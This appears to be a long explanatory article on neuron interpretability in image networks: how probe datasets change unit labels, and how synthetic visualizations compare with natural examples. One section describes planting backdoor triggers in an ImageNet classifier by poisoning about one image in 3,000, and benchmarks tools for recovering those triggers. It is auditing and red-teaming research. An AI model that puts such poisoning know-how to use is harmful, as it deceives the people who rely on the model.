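In the layer before the classifier's output, 123 units passed the threshold on both datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues judged that 69 of them received very different labels, according to the appendix, which lists every unit (they report 60 in the main text). Unit 239 was labeled "pool table" on ADE20k (score 0.069) and "horse" on Pascal (0.171). Unit 257 changed from "tent" to "bus". Other labels were stable. Unit 454 was "car" on both datasets, and unit 9 changed only from "plant" to "potted plant".

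Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether these units are polysemantic, in which case unit 239 would respond to both pool tables and horses, and each dataset would reveal only one of the two. They scored the 69 units on both of their labels, and only 7 passed the threshold for both. For the other 62, at least one label was a poor description even by NetDissect's lenient standard. Such a unit may respond to something that neither dataset labels, perhaps a shape that pool tables and horses share, but they did not test this.

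They found a similar instability in directions. They also tested TCAV, which trains a linear classifier on a layer's activations to separate images that contain a concept from images that do not, and takes the classifier's direction as the network's direction for that concept. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one direction on ADE20k and one on Pascal. Both directions separated the images well, but the cosine similarity between them averaged only 0.078, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. For "rock" it was slightly negative. In a layer of 512 units, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the agreement was barely better than chance. This resembles BERT's dataset-level concepts, although low similarity does not prove that a direction from one dataset fails on the other, since several directions can separate the same images.

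Explanations of whole classes changed too. The concepts that best predicted the class "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. This is partly because the two datasets show the same kind of scene differently. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20k's show entire bedrooms.

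Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset close to the training data. To measure closeness, they retrained the classifier's final layer to reproduce the network's own predictions on the probe images. The retrained layer matched 75.7 per cent of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7 per cent on Pascal, so even ADE20k, the closer of the two, is far from the network's training distribution.

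### Labels with a known right answer

When two datasets give a middle-layer unit different labels, we can't tell which is correct because nobody knows what the unit is for. We do know what output units are for, so *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used them to measure how much the probe dataset affects label accuracy. Its method uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The method chooses, from 20,000 words, the one whose scores best follow the unit's activation over the probe images, with most weight on the images that activate the unit strongly.

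Oikarinen and Weng compared the word chosen to label each output unit of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with the true class name, using a language model to measure how similar they were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.53 with ImageNet's validation images as the probe dataset. It fell to 0.39 with Broden, a labelled collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and to 0.37 with the training images of CIFAR-100. They conclude that labels improve when the probe data are larger or more like the training data. Size can't explain the CIFAR-100 result, because that set has 50,000 images, the same number as ImageNet's validation set. But its images are very small, so poor resolution may account for some of the drop.

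This is probably the clearest evidence from vision that top examples describe the dataset. The correct answer was known, and changing the probe dataset while keeping the same network and method made the labels worse.

### How much is only chance?

The comparison of ADE20k with Pascal doesn't control for sampling noise. Two samples from the same dataset might also produce different labels, so some of the 69 changes might have nothing to do with the source of the images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured this noise in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They resampled a probe dataset 100 times with replacement, keeping its original size, and relabelled every unit each time. The table gives the average share of runs in which a unit received its most frequent label.

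| Network | Labels from CLIP-Dissect | Labels from NetDissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 27.8% |

Labels are unstable even when the source of the images stays the same. On the ConvNeXt network, it took about seven different NetDissect labels per unit to cover 90 per cent of the runs. Labels can also change with the number of images. For one ResNet-50 unit, four probe sets of between 100 and 50,000 images gave the labels "merchandising", "slogan" and, twice, "signage".

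If a unit's most frequent label appears in 79.2 per cent of runs on average, two runs should disagree at most about 37 per cent of the time, counting any change of label. Ramaswamy and colleagues found very different labels for 56 per cent of their units, without counting near-synonyms as different. The two studies used different networks and datasets, so the comparison is loose, but chance alone probably does not explain why the labels changed between ADE20k and Pascal.

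Yan and colleagues also derive how large the sampling error can be. Suppose the score for a label is the chance that a random image with the concept excites the unit more than a random image without it. If a share $\rho$ of the images in a probe dataset $D$ contain the concept, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured score is within

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,|D|}}$$

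of the true one. Rare concepts need far more images. Because dogs are so much rarer in ADE20k than in Pascal, ADE20k would need about 21 times as many images to give the same guarantee for "dog".

The guarantee assumes that the images are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and "true" means true for that distribution. A larger sample from ADE20k brings a researcher closer to the best label for ADE20k-like images, but not necessarily for Pascal images. The theorem doesn't cover unfamiliar data, which matter most for this question.

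Yan and colleagues come closest to a recent replication on images, but they resampled one dataset, while Bolukbasi and colleagues switched between several. No one appears to have repeated the full BERT experiment in vision, with several image collections, random directions and blind annotators. The vision evidence supports the claim that labels depend on the probe dataset, but it does not yet show that the top photographs for a random direction in an image network are as convincing as those for a unit.

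### Features of the data and features of the model

The result for random directions raises a broader worry that a pattern in activations can come from the data without the network using it. Suppose a network takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and processes each separately, and in all the available data $y$ happens to follow a complicated curve as $x$ changes. Because the network computes its activations from $x$ and $y$, a researcher who plots the activations will find the curve there too. But the network doesn't use the relation between $x$ and $y$, and would behave the same way if the relation vanished.

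Real photographs contain far more such relations than any network could learn to exploit. Dogs on sofas, boats on water and huskies in snow all show up in the activations, whether or not later layers use them.

Directions can also be by-products of the network's arithmetic. Suppose ten neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer uses only the weighted sum that gives this approximation. The space of ten activations has nine more directions at right angles to that one, and the next layer ignores them all. Each ignored direction still has a value for every input, so it has top examples. These may well look related, because all ten neurons respond to $x$. Finding the direction that matters requires the next layer's weights, because nothing in the activations distinguishes it from the others.

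The standard reply is to intervene by removing a feature from the network's activations mid-computation, or adding more of it, and watching the output. If removing a supposed "snow" direction never changes any of the network's scores, the network does not use it, even if its top images show snow. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran this kind of check on language models in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They had identified attention heads (the parts that carry information from one word to another) that seemed to help predict a certain word in certain contexts. When they switched such a head off, the word's probability fell more in the contexts where they had identified the head as active than in the others. The difference was statistically clear in all three sizes of GPT-2 but small, perhaps because other heads do similar work.

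Interventions answer the simple form of the objection because they can show that the network doesn't use a feature. They are less useful for confirming a description. If removing a unit lowers the husky score, the network uses the unit, but the unit may still respond to fur, harness or snow. A direction close to one the network uses will also affect the output. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoder features in language models did as well on a test of targeted edits when held near random starting directions as when fully trained (0.73 against 0.72). They conclude that success at such edits cannot by itself distinguish learned features from a large enough set of random ones.

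Dependence on data is also not entirely a fault, because a description such as "responds to dogs" has to refer to some range of inputs, and the weights alone don't define what a dog is. The mistake is to leave that range out, since unit 239 can be most active on horses among Pascal photographs without being a horse detector.

### Broad collections and narrowly tuned units

Neo and colleagues give two reasons why their own work may escape the illusion. They studied only narrowly tuned neurons, which they chose by their weights. For each neuron, they compared the output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ with the list of numbers $e^t$ that represents each word or token $t$ in the model's vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

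$$s = \max_{t \in \mathcal{V}} \langle w_{\text{out}}, e^t \rangle$$

A high score means that the neuron pushes the model towards one particular word, and the score does not depend on any corpus. The top examples also came from the Pile, a deliberately mixed collection of code, books, academic writing and other text. All 50 of the reported sets of top examples drew on at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and most drew on four or more. A pattern found in both code and novels is less likely to be a quirk of one dataset.

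This is a reasonable defence for those neurons, but Neo and colleagues accept that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. They also did not examine how the neurons behave at lower activations.

For images, the experiment with known class names suggests that narrow tuning does not protect a label if the dataset has few examples of the right thing. An output unit is about as narrowly tuned as a unit can be, because training tied it to a single class, yet its labels became worse when the probe images came from CIFAR-100 or Broden. Labels were better when Oikarinen and Weng added Broden to the ImageNet images, with a similarity to the true names of 0.52, almost the same as with ImageNet alone. The less suitable images did little harm as long as the suitable ones were also there.

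However, a search over merged datasets shows only the examples with the highest activations overall. In the BERT study, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of a neuron's top ten activations in one corpus with its range in another, and the two overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, a merged top ten would have come entirely from one corpus, so a researcher would have seen one consistent theme and no sign of the pattern in the other corpus.

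Searching each dataset separately avoids this problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a study of how to score such interpretations, concludes from their work that researchers should choose the probe dataset carefully or confirm the interpretation on more than one. For photographs, that means keeping a separate list of top images for each source and comparing the lists. If the lists disagree, at least one of the interpretations drawn from them is too narrow or wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since every available collection may lack the same kind of image.

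## The case for synthetic images where natural examples are missing

A dataset search ranks the photographs in its dataset and returns the nine top-ranked images for every unit, even when no photograph in the dataset contains what the unit detects. Optimisation avoids this limit because it can build any pattern that fits in the pixel grid. This is the main argument of researchers who prefer synthetic images.

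The difference matters most to an outside auditor examining a finished model. Bykov and colleagues point out that developers often train models on private or very large datasets. An auditor can't get the same images and has to search a public substitute such as ImageNet. If the substitute lacks something that was in the training data, the top images may be misleading. Zhu and Cangelosi also give limited data coverage as a reason to prefer synthesis.

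### A unit that ImageNet could not explain

The best-known example is unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of CLIP ResNet50, the part of an early CLIP model that processes images. OpenAI did not disclose the model's training images. Bykov and colleagues compared the unit's top ImageNet photographs with its synthetic images, both from OpenAI Microscope, a public catalogue. The synthetic images depict Star Wars. ImageNet has no Star Wars images, partly because of copyright, so the unit's top photographs suggested the wrong concept.

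This example covers only one unit and compares just two sets of pictures. A more direct test would be to run stills from the Star Wars films and similar but unrelated pictures through the network, then compare the unit's activations. An auditor could easily do this, but would first need some reason to suspect that the unit responds to Star Wars.

### Measuring how well the two kinds of image agree

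Bykov and colleagues also built a measure of how alike two units are, the Extreme-Activation distance, which works with either kind of image. Let $\mu_j^i$ be the average activation of unit $j$ on the images that most excite unit $i$. Each unit's images then give a pair of numbers:

$$r_{ij} = \begin{pmatrix} \mu_i^i \\ \mu_j^i \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r_{ji} = \begin{pmatrix} \mu_i^j \\ \mu_j^j \end{pmatrix}$$

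The distance depends on the angle between the two pairs:

$$d(f_i, f_j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{1 - \cos(r_{ij}, r_{ji})}$$

If both units respond to each other's images in the same proportions, as the husky and malamute outputs nearly do, the distance is close to 0. If neither responds to the other's images, as with huskies and aircraft carriers, the pairs of activations are at right angles and the distance is about 0.71. A layer-wise version records the activations of every unit in the layer instead of only two.

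The natural version uses the top-activating photographs from the blocks described earlier and rescales each unit's activations to have the same average and spread over the dataset. The synthetic version uses feature visualizations and raw activations, because there is no dataset to rescale them against.

Bykov and colleagues compared the natural-image and synthetic-image versions of the measure for all 499,500 pairs of class outputs in a ResNet-18. The error between the two shrank as they optimised the synthetic images for more steps, and it was smallest when each photograph was the top-activating one from a large block. Synthetic images therefore correspond best to the photographs that activate the outputs most strongly.

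They also checked both versions against two outside standards. The first was how similar the class names are in meaning, measured with a dictionary arranged as a tree and with a set of word vectors. For the second, they trained a network on both object photographs and handwritten digits, then tested whether standard outlier detectors could pick out the ten digit outputs from the distances alone.

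| Test | Natural, pair | Synthetic, pair | Natural, layer | Synthetic, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with meaning, eight ImageNet networks | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with meaning, eight CIFAR-100 networks | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Detecting the digit outputs (0.5 is chance) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The natural version did better every time, though only narrowly in one case. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports a looser kind of agreement, in which synthetic images were consistent with the natural examples for directions that represent six concepts, including boats and horses.

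These tests all used concepts that the available photographs covered. They show that synthetic images are a fair substitute for photographs in those cases, but they don't measure how accurate synthetic images are in a case like the Star Wars unit, where the two kinds of image should give different results.

### Rediscovering planted triggers

To test whether synthetic images help where natural examples are missing, researchers need a feature that they know and the auditor does not. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) created such features in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They argue that people want interpretability tools mainly to predict how a model will behave on out-of-distribution inputs, but a tool that works from a dataset can only study features that the user can sample in advance. A user who already has the right data may learn as much by testing the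 model on it as by using the tool.

They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet after altering a small share of the images, so that the network learned to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger was present. There were four triggers of each type:

| Type of trigger | Images altered | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the image | 1 in 3,000 | Smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
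| Whole image redrawn in another style | 1 in 3,000 | Elephant-skin texture gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | about 1 in 1,500 | Fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Casper and colleagues then tested nine synthesis methods, two of them new. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. Overall, people were right no more than 50 per cent of the time with any method.

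Four methods did best on average. Two adjust an image generator until its pictures, pasted into photographs, shift the network's output towards the wrong class. Another, SNAFUE, makes such pictures and then searches 265,457 natural image patches for ones the network represents similarly. The fourth visualizes the class output with images drawn by a small pattern-generating network instead of optimized pixel by pixel. The worst results came from TABOR, a tool for recovering planted triggers, and from feature visualizations made in Fourier coordinates, which is how Bykov and colleagues made their synthetic images. No method succeeded on the style triggers. Pooling the images from all nine methods gave the best results, but not by a statistically significant margin.

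Casper and colleagues also tested 16 tools that need data, which mark the parts of a given image that influenced the network's answer. Even when the images contained a pasted trigger, most of the tools had trouble locating it better than a simple edge detector. Only one, which covers parts of the image in turn, consistently did so. Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more with less data. That is reasonable for these tools, but locating a trigger in an image is a different task from naming it, and nobody in the study looked at top-activating photographs. We therefore can't conclude from this benchmark whether synthetic images beat a dataset search.

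Natural examples did exist for some triggers. The researchers planted the fork trigger by relabelling ImageNet photographs that already contained forks. A search of ImageNet might still miss the trigger, because real cicadas probably activate the "cicada" output more strongly than forks do. Synthesis can fail for the same reason. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered their Prototype Generation method in a follow-up competition, found that maximising a class score tended to hide the trigger behind the ordinary features of the class.

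*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a modified generator method, RFLA-Gen2, beat the best average from the 2023 tests, which was 49 per cent. The competition also asked entrants to identify four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | What it works with | Secret triggers found |
|---|---|---|
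| RFLA-Gen2 | Patches from a retrained image generator | 4 |
| TextCAVs | Words | 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Pixels, with few constraints | 3 |
| FEUD | A synthetic patch, captioned and redrawn by an image generator | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Natural patches that resemble synthetic ones | 1 |

Each result comes from one team's guesses at four triggers, so the ranking is uncertain. TextCAVs offers an alternative to synthetic images when photographs are missing. It turns a word into a direction in the network's activations and measures how strongly a class score responds to that direction. It still needs some images to learn how to convert words into directions, and *TextCAVs* (2024) used 20 per cent of ImageNet's training set for a demonstration on an ordinary ResNet-50. RFLA-Gen2 and the automated form of TextCAVs also compared the altered network with a clean one, which a real auditor rarely has.

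### Newer methods and what they borrow

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to make synthetic images look more like photographs. Görgün and colleagues developed VITAL, which matches the activation statistics of real reference images, and compared it with the Fourier recipe and MACO. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at that of a typical image and optimises only its position. When they fed visualizations of ResNet-50's classes back into the network, it assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's images to the intended class, against 29.4 per cent for MACO and 21.3 per cent for the Fourier recipe. CLIP, which was not used to make the images, recognised the class in 66.6 per cent of VITAL's images and 6.7 per cent of the Fourier ones, compared with 69.1 per cent of real photographs.

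For 90 units inside the network, they compared the activations from synthetic images with those from each unit's top 50 ImageNet photographs. A score above 0.5 means that the synthetic images tend to activate the unit more than the photographs do. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier recipe 0.31 and MACO 0.26. So images from the two older methods, Fourier and MACO, usually activated the unit less than the top photographs did, even though both methods optimise for high activation.

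Görgün and colleagues also gave 42 people a version of the covered-patch task. For nine units inside the network, people answered correctly 95.2 per cent of the time with VITAL and 87.3 per cent with the Fourier recipe. The study did not include a condition with natural reference images.

However, VITAL's realism depends on having suitable real images. When the researchers picked references at random, without regard to class or the unit's activation, the results lost coherence. When they mixed 20 images from other classes into the references for a class, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent. For the Star Wars unit, an auditor with only ImageNet would have to use the same misleading photographs as references. VITAL is therefore much less useful to people who don't have suitable images.

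*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs no dataset because it generates images with Stable Diffusion, a model that draws images from text. It adjusts the words of a prompt until the resulting images strongly activate a chosen output or unit. In a user study, 100 people compared these images with ones from an earlier method, DiffExplainer, next to heatmaps of what the classifier attends to. They favoured DEXTER for matching meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for matching shape, texture and colour. *UNBOX* (2026) needs even less access to the classifier, using only its output probabilities. In one of its examples, the classifier associates the "space bar" class with typing at a keyboard.

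But when DEXTER produces a realistic picture, that is partly because Stable Diffusion draws realistic pictures for most prompts. Görgün and colleagues object that with any method that relies on an image generator, it is unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study. DEXTER can also miss features, as a set of natural images can, because a feature that Stable Diffusion can't draw, or that no available word describes, will not appear.

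### Synthetic images are also unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to using synthetic images is that they are themselves out-of-distribution, so a unit's response to one may be poor evidence of how the unit responds to anything a camera could record. Bykov and colleagues accept that their synthetic images are far from natural ones, and the layer-by-layer comparison showed that the network also processes synthetic images differently.

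*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) visualizes features inside a version of Stable Diffusion. The visualization of one sparse autoencoder feature showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The feature's top dataset examples shared this diagonal layout but no object or texture, and the layout is hard to notice from the examples alone. Making it easier to see is a real advantage of synthesis, though in this case natural examples were available.

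The strokes raised the feature's activation to between 7 and 10.6, while its maximum in normal operation was 3 to 4. For a single channel with less readable images, optimisation raised the activation to 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5. Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude that the optimisation had found an adversarial maximum for this channel, a pattern that strongly activates it without showing what it normally detects. Both cases are well outside the normal range. They differ mainly in that the strokes make sense to a person and match the dataset examples, so even here the researchers relied on natural images to decide which visualization to believe.

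A single synthetic image, like a single photograph, shows only part of what a unit responds to. Using several shows more but doesn't remove the problem. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) started from the synthetic image that most activated a class output and searched for pictures as different from it as possible that still activated the output. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, they found very different pictures that lowered the activation by only 34 per cent on average.

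The objection also suggests a fair test, which is whether synthetic images help anyone predict responses to real ones. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, ran such a test on sparse autoencoder features from two image models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They take a real image, find the patches where a feature is active, and strengthen or weaken the feature there:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\, z_k w_k$$

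Here $h$ is the model's representation of a patch, $z_k$ is the feature's activation, $w_k$ is the feature's direction and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the change. A decoder then turns the result into an image. The language model GPT-5.6-Terra used different kinds of evidence about a feature to predict which of two similar, unseen photographs activated it more. The table gives its percentage accuracy for DINOv3, where chance is 50%.

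| Evidence shown | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating photographs | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| The same plus edited images | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top- and low-activating photographs | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The edited images raised accuracy by one or two points on the bird and car datasets, where photographs of different species or models look much alike, and lowered it on ImageNet. With SigLIP 2, they helped a little on all four datasets. Adding photographs that barely activate the feature helped more in every case. Synthetic images can therefore carry some information about real inputs that top photographs lack, but the gain is small. These images were edits of real photographs, which should be closer to natural images than images optimised from noise are, and the test photographs came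 from the same datasets as the examples.

### Using a synthetic image as a lead

A synthetic image can still help researchers decide which real images to look for, even if the objection rules out treating it as proof of what a unit detects. Bykov and colleagues used synthetic images this way with a unit in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, whose synthetic images contained marks resembling Chinese characters. ImageNet has no class for such marks, so they built a test by adding watermarks of random characters to ordinary photographs. A watermarked image activated the unit more than a plain one 94 per cent of the time. A similar unit for Latin text in another network scored 84 per cent, and still scored 81 per cent after they retrained the whole network on chest X-rays.

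The watermark test needed only a correct guess and a way to make or collect matching photographs, so the first synthetic image didn't have to be realistic. An auditor could follow the same steps for a feature missing from every available dataset, as long as the synthetic image is clear enough to suggest what to collect.

A synthetic image that shows nothing unusual is much weaker evidence. In the 2023 benchmark, each of the four style triggers changed the network's answer at least 82 per cent of the time, and none of the nine methods reliably helped people identify them.

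## Why the top images change when the data change

When researchers swap one probe dataset for another, the network's weights stay the same, so any given image still produces the same activation. Only the images it is ranked against change. That alone can give a unit completely different top examples, as it did for the BERT neurons and seems to have done for many of the scene classifier's units.

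### A unit with two triggers

Suppose a unit computes

$$f(x) = \max(4s,\; 9w)$$

where $s$ is the strength of a striped texture in the image and $w$ the strength of a watermark, each from 0 to 1. The probe dataset has 50,000 photographs. Many contain stripes and none has a watermark, so the activation is always $4s$ and never exceeds 4. The top nine images are zebras, awnings and striped shirts. A researcher would call the unit a stripe detector, and could use that description to predict its response to any other photograph in the dataset.

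If we add 300 photographs with clear watermarks, each with $w$ of at least 0.5, they all score 4.5 or more, which no striped photograph can reach. All nine top images then have watermarks, and the highest-scoring striped photograph ranks 301st. The unit has not changed, and the striped photographs activate it as much as before.

Taking the top image from each of many separate blocks, as Bykov and colleagues do, would help a little. If a researcher shuffled the 50,300 images into 100 blocks, each block would hold three watermarked images on average, and about five blocks would hold none. The top images from those five would have stripes and the rest would have watermarks, so an attentive reader might notice the stripes.

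Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formula that makes the role of the data explicit. They explain a feature with a whole distribution of images, in which image $x$ has probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how common the image is in the source, $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours high activations, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two sources give different explanations of the same unit because $p$ depends on the choice of data, even though the network determines $f$. With $\beta = 1$, an image with a full-strength watermark gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of one with full-strength stripes. The 300 watermarked images, at full strength, would have the same total weight as about 44,500 fully striped ones.

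As $\beta$ grows, all the weight in a finite dataset moves to the images with the highest activation, which gives the ordinary top image. A top-nine list is also a hard cut-off, since each image is either on it or not. Zhou and colleagues compared hard cut-offs with gradual weighting in a two-dimensional toy problem. Raising a target activation from 6 to 6.08 changed the distribution about twice as much with the hard cut-off (0.032) as with gradual weighting (0.015), on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). Gradual weighting therefore makes the selection change less abruptly, but the selection still depends on $p$.

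Showing more images does not remove this dependence on the data. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* uses a million random ImageNet training photographs to map the combinations of neurons that commonly fire together, and it lists dependence on the sampled data as one limitation of these maps.

### A real watermark in ImageNet

ImageNet has a watermark problem much like the one in the invented example. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found that many training photographs of the class "carton" have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the names of carton factories or their contact people. None of the validation photographs of cartons has one.

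To test whether networks rely on watermarks, Li and colleagues placed a transparent one in Chinese characters over every validation photograph. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent, and the average probability it gave to "carton" rose from 0.07 to about 7.6 per cent. On photographs of cartons, its accuracy rose by 40 percentage points. These effects did not require the characters to match those in the training images, so the network seems to respond to the presence of a watermark and not to its wording.

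Researchers often use the validation set as their probe dataset, but its carton images would not reveal that the "carton" output also responds to watermarks. Li and colleagues measured predictions and did not rank images by activation, so their experiment does not show which nine images would activate the output most. It does show that a network can depend heavily on a pattern that is missing from the validation images researchers would naturally check.

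The validation set has 50 photographs of each class and is supposed to be a fresh sample from the same source as the training set. If a tenth of all carton photographs had watermarks, 50 independent draws would include none of them only 0.5 per cent of the time ($0.9^{50}$). Li and colleagues do not say how common the watermark is, but either it is fairly uncommon or the two sets differ by more than chance.

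Larger training collections contain the watermark too. Li and colleagues found it on carton photographs in LAION, a collection of up to two billion images used to train versions of CLIP. Adding the watermark raised the tested CLIP models' accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, although those models had not been trained on ImageNet's labels.

### Missing and rare patterns

Four causes can make a unit's top images differ between datasets. The simplest is that one dataset lacks a pattern the unit responds to, or has very few examples of it. How few is too few depends on the size of the dataset. If a share $p$ of the images in a source contain the pattern, then $N$ independent draws contain none with probability

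$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

and the number of examples follows a Poisson distribution with mean $Np$. The table gives the results for $N = 50{,}000$, the size of ImageNet's validation set. It assumes that every image with the pattern excites the unit more than every image without it, as a clear watermark does in the invented case.

| How common the pattern is | Expected examples | Absent | Fills 1 to 4 of the top nine | Fills 5 or more |
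|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | almost never | almost never | almost always |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 43% | 56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 39% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% | almost never |

In the row for 1 in 10,000, the pattern is almost certainly in the dataset, but the chance that it fills most of the top nine places is close to even. Two researchers who each draw 50,000 images from the same source would disagree about whether it does 49 per cent of the time, even with no shift in the data. The pattern would fill all nine places only 7 per cent of the time, so the list would usually be mixed, and a researcher might dismiss two or three odd images as noise.

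A larger dataset is more likely to include a rare pattern, but it may need to be very large. If a pattern appears in a fraction $p$ of images, a researcher needs about $3/p$ images for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. For a pattern found once in a million images, that is three million. ImageNet's training set, with about 1.28 million images, would have a 28 per cent chance of missing such a pattern. These figures are optimistic because real photographs are not independent draws. If all the examples come from one website, a dataset tends to include either many of them or none.

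Dogs are much rarer in ADE20k than in Pascal, but about 100 of ADE20k's 19,733 images contain them, which is more than enough to fill a unit's top nine. If a unit's top nine images show dogs on Pascal and something else on ADE20k, a shortage of dogs cannot be the reason. The dogs in ADE20k may, however, be smaller, partly hidden or in different poses.

For sparse autoencoder features, the pattern may also be missing from the data used to train the autoencoder. If no feature stands for the pattern, adding examples to the probe dataset will not reveal it. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that unfamiliar inputs change which directions in a layer carry most of the activation, while the autoencoder still reconstructs the directions that mattered on familiar inputs. The paper proves that the resulting gap grows at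 most in proportion to a measure of the shift, so the gap must be small when the shift is small, but it can also be small when the shift is large.

### Attributes that accompany the real cause

A description can also fail when nothing new activates the unit. The top images may share a conspicuous attribute that happens to accompany what the unit responds to, and the two may not occur together in another dataset. *Feature Visualization* gives examples from one layer of GoogLeNet. One unit's top photographs suggest baseballs, but its synthetic image suggests stripes. Another unit's top photographs suggest animal faces, although it may respond only to snouts. A third unit could respond to clouds or to fluffiness in general. On a dataset without baseballs, the first unit's top images would presumably show other striped things, and a researcher might think the unit's meaning had changed.

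Sometimes one odd photograph is enough to distinguish what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. A simple visualization of another unit in that layer looks like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. A more varied set of synthetic images, some without eyes, suggested that the unit responds mainly to fur. One of the dataset examples supported this, because it showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, while "dog" and "fur" explained the other photographs equally well.

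Some of the label changes between ADE20k and Pascal may have this cause. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that unit 435 was labeled "runway" on ADE20k and "airplane" on Pascal, and counted the two labels as similar. They counted the change in unit 341, from "sea" to "boat", as radical. But boats are usually on water, so this unit may respond to the same thing in both datasets, perhaps the line where a hull meets the sea. A researcher could not tell from the labels alone, and would need to test the unit on photographs of boats on land and of empty sea.

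Disabling a unit may not show exactly what it responds to either. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes a unit in a ResNet-50 that responds mainly to cats' eyes. When the researchers disabled it, the network lost accuracy mainly on feline classes. "Cat" would be a natural description and would fit that result, but it would wrongly predict that the unit responds to cats seen from behind.

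### Polysemantic units

If a unit is polysemantic, both themes can be right. For InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, the top images would show only cats in a collection of pet photographs and cars in a collection of street scenes. The unit in the invented example is also polysemantic, since it responds to both stripes and watermarks.

Even a class output can respond to something besides its class. Bykov and colleagues found that the "broom" and "safe" outputs of a ResNet-18 respond strongly to some of the same photographs, although brooms and safes look nothing alike. The shared photographs all had watermarks. Someone who looked only at the top images for "broom" might not have noticed this pattern.

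A polysemantic unit differs from one with a misleading companion attribute in how it responds to each theme alone. The cat-and-car unit should respond strongly both to cats without cars and to cars without cats. Only 7 of the scene classifier's 69 relabelled units passed the test for both labels, so few seemed to respond this way. But the test can easily miss a second trigger because of how NetDissect computes its score.

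The marked area $M$ is always 0.5 per cent of the dataset, and its overlap with a concept's area $L_c$ cannot be larger than $L_c$ itself, so

$$\text{IoU}_c \le \frac{|L_c|}{|M|}$$

To reach the threshold of 0.04, a concept must therefore cover at least 0.02 per cent of the dataset. Suppose horses appear in one photograph in 1,000 and fill a tenth of each. They cover 0.01 per cent, so no unit could receive the label "horse", even one that responds only to horses. Unit 239, labelled "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal, scored 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20k and zero for "pool table" on Pascal. Low scores like these could mean that the unit does not respond to the concept or that the dataset contains very little of it, so more of the 69 units may be polysemantic than the test suggests.

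### Rankings without a scale

A top-nine list always contains nine images, however weak the response. Suppose a researcher probes the unit $\max(4s, 9w)$ with 50,000 underwater photographs that have no watermarks and hardly any stripes, so that $s$ never exceeds 0.05. The highest possible activation is 0.2, about 2 per cent of what a watermark can produce. The top nine images might all show rippled sand and look as coherent as the zebras did, so the researcher couldn't tell from the images alone that the unit barely responded.

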